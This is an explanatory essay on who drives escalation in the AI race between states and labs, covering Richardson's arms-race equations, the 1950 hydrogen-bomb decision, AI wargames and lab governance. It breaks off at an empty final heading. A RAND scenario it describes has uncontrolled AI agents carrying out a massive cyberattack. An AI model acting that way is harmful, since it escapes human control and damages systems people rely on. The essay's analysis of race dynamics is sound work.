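# Which actors drive escalation in the AI arms race among states and labs

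## What escalation means in the AI race, and how to tell who drives it

The "AI arms race" is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence and use it for commercial and military purposes. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a "lab" is a company or institute that trains them. The best-known labs are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) or Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax). The US and Chinese governments can fund the labs, regulate them, buy from them and cut them off from foreign technology. Other states matter because they supply the labs or host their data centres. Taiwan is the clearest case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there. Taiwan's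 disputed status also already raises fears of a conflict between the United States and China.

Listing what these competitors do is fairly easy, but establishing who decides it, and under what pressure, is harder. Everyday talk of "China" racing and "America" responding hides this question by treating each country as a single decision-maker.

### Steps that a rival is likely to answer

Escalation has a fairly settled meaning in the study of international crises. *Back to the Brink*, a report from the Dutch strategic studies institute HCSS, describes it as a rise in the intensity of a dispute, which occurs when one state changes its behaviour in a way that at least one other state sees as crossing a threshold. The useful part of this definition is that it depends on how the other state sees the change. An escalation step in the AI race is a decision that raises the speed, stakes or risk of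 the race and that a rival is likely to answer. Restraint is a decision to slow, pause, limit or share control of development when going faster was possible. Both terms cover only decisions, so a lucky research result is not an escalation step, even if it speeds up the race.

Spending is the most familiar kind of escalation step. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Funding such a programme would be an escalation step, but the commission only proposed it.

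A release can have the same effect. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which does extra computation before it answers. The company disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked. The American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that competitors then redirected their efforts towards it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

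The nearest public example of reduced testing is a change of rules. In one of his first acts in office, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order, which had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies. This removed a duty to report but left each lab to decide whether to test less.

American export controls on advanced chips are the main example of denying technology to a rival. The US government has loosened them repeatedly and now lets Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Loosening the controls is hard to classify as escalation or de-escalation, because it eases one source of hostility but also gives Chinese labs more computing power to speed up their work.

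Escalation also includes the military use of AI. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, ordered the integration of AI into various military systems, arguing that "speed wins". He added that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave as people intend.

### The dispute over the words "arms race"

Political scientists defined "arms race" narrowly long before anyone applied the term to AI. The definition that matters most in the AI debate comes from Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) lists its conditions. Two or more nations must increase their military spending at the same time and at an abnormal rate. The increase must come from the competitive pressure of the military rivalry, not from domestic forces outside it. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities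 and highly interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at above 10 percent and as much as 20 to 25 percent.

Wallace, by contrast, used "escalation" to mean a dispute turning into war. In his data, 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of the 71 that did not follow one. Critics attacked his methods and choice of cases, and later research found arms races dangerous only in some circumstances, so we can infer little about AI from these figures.

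Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that military AI fails Wallace's test. He accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about comparable strength and interdependent policies, but says they fail the one about spending. An independent estimate for fiscal year 2020 put the AI-related research and development in the US defence budget at about $5 billion, roughly 0.7 percent of a total of over $700 billion. He also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Including private investment would make total AI spending far larger, but most of that money does not go into weapons, which he thinks further weakens the case for the word "arms".

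Scharre limited the spending argument to the time of writing, with the words "at least at present". The argument about general-purpose technology has held up better, but it also exposes a weakness in using military budgets as the threshold. If the technology that decides military strength comes out of private labs, those budgets will miss much of the competition. Biologists use "arms race" more loosely, for predator and prey adapting to each other in a runaway escalation. Scharre thinks this sense could fit a contest between militaries to automate ever faster decisions, which would leave both worse off.

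Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because a race has a finish line and competition in AI has none. Knowledge leaks through publications, copying and the movement of researchers, so a leader who speeds up often speeds up the followers too. The only way to win for good would be to disable the rival permanently. This is a strong objection to a policy of "winning" but a weaker one to the term "arms race", because military arms races never had finish lines either. The historian Joseph Maiolo made that observation about arms races in general, according to *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020).

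The term is easiest to defend when it describes a race to advanced AI itself. Rendall and colleagues use it for a contest to be first to reach AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow. They argue that if AI helps build better AI, it could improve very rapidly, and some writers think that whoever got there first could dominate the world. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because a lasting lead would require self-improvement with exponential returns. Technologies normally show diminishing returns, and hardware and electricity would hold the leader back. Nobody can settle that disagreement yet, but the possibility may be enough to influence decision-makers. An official who sees a one-in-ten chance of a decisive lead has a reason to hurry, which gives his counterpart in a rival country reason to worry.

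Rendall and colleagues nevertheless doubt that such a race is under way. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They agree that people and organisations associated with the United States built most of the story of a two-sided race, and note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. An arms race in AI is a contest in which each side speeds up towards advanced AI because it fears what the other will do with a lead, and whether both governments are in one is an empirical question.

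### The security dilemma

Scharre's preferred term is "security dilemma". In its standard form, which the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), policies that increase one state's security tend to decrease that of others. The dilemma arises because no authority above states can enforce their agreements. Jervis's *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* adds that even a government certain of its rival's good intentions today must consider that they may change, and cannot credibly promise that its own will not. States with compatible goals can therefore end up in competition, and even at war. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the dilemma as the rational basis of Jervis's "spiral model", in which each side's precautions increase the other's fears.

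Scharre gives an example from the First World War, when Germany took up chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant military advantage.

The dilemma is stronger in some conditions than in others. Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does little harm and exploiting others brings little gain, when mutual cooperation brings large benefits and mutual failure to cooperate does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Most of these conditions are partly matters of judgement. An adviser who persuades a president that second place means ruin makes being exploited seem more harmful, which worsens the dilemma even if nobody builds anything. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that talk of a race creates the dilemma it claims to describe. In their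 account, one side's faster investment looks like aggressive intent to the other, and the other's response is then taken as proof that the race is real.

The US government could bind OpenAI and Google at once, but no government has that power over Washington and Beijing. Scharre recalls a similar use of this power in financial markets, where high-speed automated trading helped cause sudden crashes and regulators responded with "circuit breakers", rules that halt trading for everyone when prices move too fast. If two American labs cut their safety tests for fear of each other, they face something like a security dilemma, but only for as long as their government lets it continue. The government is therefore a possible driver of escalation even if it took none of the steps itself.

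### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, put the process of action and reaction into two equations. Let *x* be the level of arms on one side and *y* the level on the other. In the AI race they might stand for computing power. The rates at which they change are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to what the other has. The numbers *a* and *b* measure cost, fatigue and restraint, which hold a side back more as it builds more. The constants *g* and *h*, which Richardson called grievances, represent internal motives that would push a side to build even if its rival had nothing. For a lab, these could include investors' demands or a founder's ambition.

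If *a* and *b* are 1, *k* and *l* are 0.5, and *g* and *h* are 1, both sides settle at 2. At that level, the reaction to the rival adds 1, the inner drive adds 1, and cost takes away 2, so neither side's level changes. If *k* and *l* rise to 1.2, each side reacts to its rival more strongly than its own costs hold it back, and there is no positive level at which they could stop. Starting from zero, both reach about 8.6 after five units of time and about 32 after ten. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the general rule that the two sides settle if *ab* is greater than *kl* and escalate without limit if *ab* is smaller.

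Other values show how the influences differ:

| Change to the first case | a, b | k, l | g, h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | Both settle at 2 |
| No reaction to the rival | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Both settle at 1 |
| Twice the inner drive | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 | Both settle at 4 |
| Inner drive on one side only | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | They settle at 1.33 and 0.67 |
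| Stronger reaction | 1, 1 | 1.2, 1.2 | 1, 1 | Both run away |
| Stronger reaction, more restraint | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.2, 1.2 | 1, 1 | Both settle at 3.33 |

In the first case, half of each side's level comes from its own drives, since each would have built up to 1 alone. Doubling the inner drives doubles the level but cannot cause a runaway, which depends only on the balance between reaction and restraint. In the fourth row, one side has no reason of its own to build but still reaches 0.67, only because it reacts to the other. If Rendall and colleagues are right about Beijing, that row comes closest to the outcome they fear the race story could bring about.

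Contented rivals' arms levels can also grow without limit if the rivals react strongly enough and start from a high enough level. Richardson suspected that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent (*g* and *h*) is really defensiveness (*k* and *l*). He also tried a variant in which each side reacts only to the difference between the two levels, but judged it inadequate because it always settles and arms races do occur. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction delay to the original equations and finds that a long enough delay can turn a settled level into repeating cycles of build-up and relaxation.

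Estimating *k* and *g* from real data is hard. Richardson tested his model on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Yearly growth went from about 3 percent to 5, then 11, then 21, and the model fitted very well. But Smith explains that accelerating growth of this sort could equally come from processes inside each country, such as a politically influential arms industry, with no reaction to the rival. It could also come from both sides responding to a third country. Smith reports that most surveys of the later research find only limited evidence that military spending follows stable equations of Richardson's type over time. India and Pakistan had seemed a better case, but the pattern broke down after 1997, at about the time both went nuclear.

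Rising AI spending on both sides of the Pacific is similarly ambiguous, since it is equally compatible with mutual fear and with investors on each side wanting returns. Developers can rush safety work even without a rival. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard because of schedule pressure. The hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline, which belongs under *g* in Richardson's terms.

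Another limit of the model is that it treats each side as a single mind with one level of fear and one level of fatigue. Smith notes that Richardson left open whether the actors are countries, alliances or individual decision makers. Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". We need to know whether a lab's board or a president's advisers do stop to think, and who makes them. The AI race also has more than two sides, and Smith points out that three countries can form an unstable group even when every pair among them would be stable. Some later models of AI races add a trade-off between speed and safety, but *k* still depends on somebody's decision.

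### Three tests for driving a step

Finding out who drives escalation requires examining particular decisions, not just countries or companies as a whole. We can ask the same three questions about each decision, including decisions to show restraint.

Who proposed an escalatory step is the easiest thing to check, because memos, minutes and testimony often record it. Its importance is also the easiest to overrate, since several people in a large organisation may propose the same thing in the same month, and most proposals are never adopted.

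Asking who could have stopped an escalation step helps identify its decision circle, the people whose agreement is enough to take the step or whose refusal is enough to stop it. Formal powers are only a starting point. A safety chief who would lose the job by using a written veto has less power than the organisation chart suggests, and an investor with no seat on the board may have more.

One test of whether a person or an influence drives escalation is whether somebody else would have taken much the same step at about the same time without them. This test comes closest to what "driving" means, but it is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that did not happen. Plans drafted before a rival moved can help, as can the conduct of similar labs that lacked the influence.

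The answers can differ even in a simple case. Suppose a lab plans to release a model at the end of June, after eight weeks of safety tests. In April a rival releases a better one. The head of product proposes releasing in mid-May and cutting the tests to three weeks. Only the chief executive can refuse. She has rejected earlier requests to speed up in response to rivals, but this time she agrees, because in February the lab's largest investor made its next payment conditional on a release before June, and the lab cannot pay its bills without the money. The finance director had already drafted the same proposal in March.

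The head of product proposed the step, and the chief executive could have stopped it. Without the head of product, however, the chief executive would have received the finance director's draft instead, with the same result. Without the investor, the chief executive would have refused again, and the lab would have kept the June date and the eight weeks of tests. By the third test, then, the investor drove the step, despite attending no meeting about the release. The rival did not, although any newspaper would have given its model as the cause, because the lab would have released its own model in May anyway.

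One could also ask why the investor wanted a release before June. If the investor feared that same rival, then part of what looked like internal drive was a reaction to the rival that reached the lab through its funding.

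## What happens when a few people decide

In the invented example of the lab, the chief executive alone could have refused the early release. Real decisions about powerful technology often rest with nearly as few people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled AI races, one between two superpowers and the other among about five companies, though he allows that there may be as few as two companies or as many as a dozen.

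Cost explains part of this concentration. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that the latest models need so much computing power that a few companies, and the states that govern them, have far more influence over AI than anyone else. Expertise is also scarce. Ferguson puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds.

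Secrecy further reduces the number of people who can inform a decision, because it keeps facts even from official advisers. George Kennan, the US secretary of state's senior adviser on nuclear policy in 1949, never knew or asked how many atomic bombs his country had. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recounted this in The New York Review of Books in 1982. His essay draws on the official history of the American nuclear programme and on published government documents.

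Urgency also reduces the number of people who decide, since consulting others takes time, and officials who expect a rival's breakthrough within months may feel they have none. Legal authority can leave a decision to one person, as in the American nuclear programme, where the largest decisions fell to the president.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

The American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb is one of the best-documented cases of a small group escalating an arms race. The bombs dropped on Japan released energy by splitting atoms. A hydrogen bomb also fuses them, and its power has no fixed upper limit. In 1949 nobody knew how to build one, or even whether it was possible.

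On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Twelve days later Lewis Strauss wrote to his fellow members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the five-member body that ran the American programme. He called for an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb, which insiders called the "Super", with money and talent comparable to those behind the first atomic weapons. He wrote that the aim was to stay ahead. The physicists Ernest Lawrence, Luis Alvarez and Edward Teller soon took the same view, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Strauss also approached Truman through an old friend on the president's staff and received encouragement.

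Strauss himself asked the AEC to consult its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer whose word on technical questions had almost always been final. They met for a weekend at the end of October. Every member present hoped the country could avoid developing the weapon. The majority, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that the United States pledge to hold back if other nations did. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who cheated.

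The AEC's members then split three to two against the Super. On 19 November Truman asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. Their first meeting was so stormy that Acheson shuttled between the other two, and the three met only once more.

The Super's supporters lobbied Truman without waiting for the committee. McMahon sent him a 5,000-word brief, and Johnson sent him a paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The scientists on the advisory committee kept to the secrecy rules and did not lobby, which Rabi later regretted. By 19 January 1950 Truman had decided that the chiefs' position made good sense. He pressed Acheson for an early report because journalists had begun to write about the question.

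At a seven-minute meeting on 31 January, the three men gave Truman a two-page recommendation to go ahead. He cut short Lilienthal's speech of regret and did not read the supporting analysis. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case they had no choice.

Truman's order was less clear than the next day's headlines suggested. The political scientist Warner Schilling (1961) aptly subtitled *The H-Bomb Decision*, his study of the episode, "how to decide without actually choosing". Truman's public statement told the AEC only to "continue its work". The recommendation had included a paragraph explicitly leaving the decision on development for later, but Acheson removed it. The order for an all-out effort followed in secret in March.

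Strauss made the first recorded proposal, but only Truman could have stopped it. Neither the scientists who opposed it nor the AEC majority could veto it. Acheson, the secretary of state, perhaps came closest, because siding with Lilienthal would have left the president with a divided committee. But Truman had largely made up his mind before the committee reported.

The United States would probably have made the decision at about the same time without Strauss, because several scientists and a powerful senator were soon making the same case, and the paper that persuaded Truman came from the Joint Chiefs. A decision in January 1950 is much harder to imagine without the Soviet test. Strauss was responding to the test, and Truman's last question was about what the Russians could do. The test therefore influenced the timing more than any one person in Washington did. The American decision probably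 did not drive the Soviet one, since Bundy found no evidence that Stalin's government ever hesitated.

A larger circle might well have made the same choice. McMahon hinted to the White House that Congress would react badly to a refusal. Strauss later claimed that the decision had come just in time, but the physicist Herbert York disagreed. After comparing the two countries' actual tests, he concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb and still built its own in time, protected by its much larger stock of atomic bombs. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks that any president who held back alone would have suffered very severe political damage if the Soviets then seemed to succeed.

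The small circle most clearly affected which options reached Truman. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between racing ahead and holding back alone. But nobody offered him a third course, in which the American and Soviet governments would agree not to test hydrogen bombs. Such a ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, and theoretical research could have continued. Fermi and Rabi had written something close to this idea, but there is no record that anyone asked them to elaborate or that Acheson studied it. A naval aide had suggested that the committee of three consult people of the calibre of Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant, but the staff who did the work were less eminent and less independent, and kept to their own agencies' agendas.

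Bundy concedes that Stalin might have refused and that he drew up his own version of the plan with hindsight. Bundy was also a friend of Oppenheimer's and was arguing for a new test ban when he wrote, which gave him a reason to see a missed opportunity. It is easier to show that the advice was incomplete than to show what the missing advice would have been.

### Why small circles may escalate

The best-known theory of bad decisions in small groups comes from the psychologist Irving Janis. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he argued that members of a close-knit group can value agreement so highly that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. This is more likely when the group is cut off from outside opinion and its leader states a preference early. Members then keep their doubts to themselves and take silence for consent. Janis's cases included the failed American-backed invasion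 of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted them with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when many of the Bay of Pigs advisers worked under different rules and President Kennedy stayed away from some of their meetings so that they would argue more freely.

The experimental support for Janis's groupthink theory is weak. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (1977), Flowers gave small teams a problem to solve and varied how well the members knew each other and how their leader behaved. Teams with a directive leader proposed fewer solutions and brought up fewer facts. Closeness, which is central to Janis's theory, made no clear difference. Aldag and Fuller, in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), objected that most of the support came from case studies of decisions already known to have failed. A researcher who looks for suppressed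 doubts only after disasters cannot tell how often they also precede success. The evidence is better for the effect of leaders than for that of close-knit groups, which suggests that a president or chief executive who speaks first may do more harm than a friendly team.

The participants in the hydrogen bomb decision disagreed openly and often bitterly, so it is a poor example of groupthink. Bundy blames polarisation. On 21 October Oppenheimer still thought that exploring the Super was unavoidable, but less than ten days later he opposed any development. Bundy attributes this change partly to disgust at the lobbying. Lilienthal considered Strauss a dirty fighter and did not look for a middle ground. With so few people in the debate, two or three bad relationships could prevent a compromise.

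Small circles also lack outside checks, which matters because each additional independent veto makes a risky step less likely. Suppose every member of a circle must approve a risky step, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so. One person approves the step 80 percent of the time, three people 51 percent, and five people 33 percent. The benefit depends on independent judgement. If four members follow the fifth, the group of five approves the step 80 percent of the time, the same as one person.

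Leaders may also assume the worst about a rival. In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt decided almost alone to pursue the atomic bomb because he feared a German effort that, in Bundy's judgement, did not exist in the form he imagined. In a paper included in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's technology, whether or not they are right. A government that similarly misjudges a rival's AI, and thinks it is about to make a disarming first strike possible, might attack to prevent it. But pessimists are sometimes right, as Truman's advisers were when they assumed that the Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb.

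### Why few people can also stop a race

A pause is harder to reach when everyone must approve it. If five people must all agree to stop a programme that otherwise continues, any one of them can keep it going. In a race, work usually continues until somebody halts it, so a chief executive or president who can act alone may be able to stop sooner than a large committee.

A small group can also bargain with a rival more easily. Its negotiators can suggest a concession in private and drop it if the other side shows no interest, without having to defend it at home. When many officials are involved, they can block such offers before they reach the rival. In autumn 1949 Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any arms control plan less strict than the existing American proposal would cause too much dissent inside the government to win approval in time. The test ban therefore failed to reach Truman partly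 because so many officials would have had to accept it.

The 1963 test ban is the most useful documented case of a few people choosing restraint. American, British and Soviet negotiators had discussed a ban since 1958 without reaching a treaty. In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. His envoy, Averell Harriman, began negotiating on 15 July, and Kennedy allowed only a small group in Washington to read Harriman's cables. On 25 July the three governments initialled a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Like the idea that had failed to reach Truman, the treaty required no inspections on another country's territory.

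The small circle could not complete the treaty without the consent of the US Senate, which approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that there were safeguards, including an active programme of underground tests. Both superpowers kept testing underground, so the treaty limited one part of the arms race but left them largely free to develop new warheads. Bundy regards the Eisenhower and Kennedy years as better examples of presidents trying to understand nuclear questions for themselves, though he was Kennedy's adviser and hardly a neutral judge.

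Timing also limits what a few people can stop. Early in 1952 the science administrator Vannevar Bush privately urged Acheson to hold off the first American hydrogen bomb test, arguing that it would end the chance of blocking the weapon. Acheson thought the programme had too much technical success and political support to change course. Bush never reached Truman, and the test took place that November.

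Ferguson hopes for a similar bargain over AI, and calls for a new détente, or easing of tension, based on arms control. He argues that less rivalry between the superpowers would also reduce American companies' need to act ruthlessly. Hopes for the meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping rest on much the same reasoning. Yet Ferguson has a low opinion of both leaders and of several chief executives, and a bargain among so few people depends heavily on who they are.

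### What small teams did in simulated AI races

Researchers can run the same imaginary AI race with many groups of people, but they can't rerun the hydrogen bomb decision with different advisers. The largest set of such games comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that Gruetzemacher and colleagues helped to create. Their study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

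Two teams usually play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. In each turn a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among AI projects. All the teams choose at the same time and can keep their moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. Most games had 8 to 12 players, with two or three people making each team's decisions.

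The players included staff from AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as students and academics. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or AI governance. Another 5 games took place at conferences on effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

When research was public, the company teams almost always began to race. They talked to governments about safety but often neglected it in their own research until near the end. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. The parties agreed to slow down or develop that AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources defected.

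In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly told the team about to deploy the most advanced AI that it could delay. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. Many of the players already knew about AI risks, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their choices. Teams may have seen no point in holding back on the final turn, since they would have no later turn in which to benefit. Real companies have no such deadline, and some paused training in 2026.

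Restraint was more common earlier in the games. Some teams agreed to pause before anyone reached the final level of AI, and the facilitators say this often prevented a catastrophe, though they admit such a pause may be less realistic. Cooperation usually came about when a government took control of its companies or partnered with them. That supports the view that a few people with authority can slow a race, but those people needed time, trust and a way to check compliance.

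RAND, an American research organisation, has run shorter exercises about AI crises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe one scenario, Robot Insurgency, in a report from the *Infinite Potential* series. In it, 10 to 16 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each exercise lasted two hours and required no preparation. Across four runs, players first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin and later learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. Players who suspected China favoured responses incompatible with those favoured by players who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI.

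In another *Infinite Potential* study, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario closer to an AI race. Players learned from simulated intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those most worried about AI safety leaned towards an understanding with China, even if it meant giving up some American advantage. The runs do not establish whether players' beliefs shaped their recommendations, since those who already favoured confrontation may have found the idea of a lasting advantage more convincing.

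A third RAND scenario, also in the *Infinite Potential* series, had more players but dealt with the misuse of AI to create biological threats rather than a race. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts.

All these exercises are weak evidence about how real leaders would behave. Players risk no money, careers or lives, and a two-hour meeting leaves out the months of lobbying that shaped Truman's choice. In Intelligence Rising, the same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the study, and they acknowledge that this may introduce bias. They had completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones.

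Some results also come partly from the games' rules. The designers deliberately made companies advance faster than governments could respond unless the government teams acted early, so the slow governments in the games are weak evidence about real ones. The studies also did not compare small teams with large ones facing the same choice, so we cannot tell from them whether a larger group would have shown more restraint.

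## How company leaders decide to speed up or hold back

In the Intelligence Rising games, the two or three players who ran each company answered to nobody, whereas real chief executives answer, at least formally, to boards, shareholders and safety committees. Those bodies' power to stop a training run or a release varies widely among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

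Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and his special shares give him a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove him. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, which he controls, as The Standard reported in *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes but let the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, run the company. Meta, xAI and Google have published rules for handling dangerous models, but the people who apply them ultimately report to these leaders.

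OpenAI began as a charity, and a non-profit foundation still appoints the directors of the business. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release a model after hearing from an internal advisory group. A Safety and Security Committee of directors can overrule the decision. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, she secured a commitment that this committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds permitted it.

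Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. Its seven co-founders jointly control one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and each has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority of the seven is enough, four people can outvote all the public shareholders. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the board. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit explained in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

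Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the trust had less control over the board than the rules suggest. On 7 October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill, but one of those four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

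In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus closely and found that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), its members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official.

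### OpenAI's board crisis

The clearest test of a formal veto came on 17 November 2023, when four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal authority to remove him without anyone else's consent.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. On 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

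OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days. They were not trying to stop a training run or a release, and Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive, said they had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The episode still matters here because a board that cannot remove a chief executive will struggle to enforce a refusal to train or release a model. Lawyers who reviewed the affair concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers. The directors lost because the staff could have left en masse for Microsoft, although neither the employees nor Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, had a vote on the board.

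Anthropic's rules allow a similar alliance of founders and employees to overrule the trust. The outcome of a dispute between the trust and Amodei would therefore depend largely on which side the staff took.

Directors also need to know about a step before they can stop it. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

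### Two code reds and a withdrawn promise

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Pichai redirected teams to AI products, and Page and Brin, who had stepped back from daily work, joined strategy meetings. According to the same newspaper, a January 2023 presentation described a "green lane" for faster reviews of possible harms and a plan to reconsider how much risk the company would accept.

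Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that internal reviewers had judged Bard not ready and that a group of senior leaders released it anyway, calling it an experiment.

Google had already built a similar system, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public partly to protect its reputation. It would probably have released a chatbot eventually even if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. But without that launch, it is hard to explain why Google sped up its reviews and announced its own chatbot less than ten weeks later. By the third test, OpenAI drove both the timing of the step and how much care Google took over it.

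In late 2025 OpenAI came under pressure from Google, which released Gemini 3 on 18 November. At the start of December Altman declared a code red at OpenAI and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising and agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. One of its executives said the model had been in development for many months, so the code red can only have changed the release date slightly, and it had more effect on what staff worked on.

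Both companies declared a code red because a rival's product threatened to take their users, not because they had evidence that a rival was about to reach AGI.

In response to competition, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. The promise had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 until a new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were advancing so quickly.

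The argument is reasonable if the company that stops really is more careful than the ones that continue. But every company can believe this about itself, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will stop.

Anthropic was more cautious that spring than its new policy required. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post otherwise critical of Anthropic, reported the claim. If the claim is right, the delay began in the same month that the company withdrew its promise to pause.

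### The pauses of 2026

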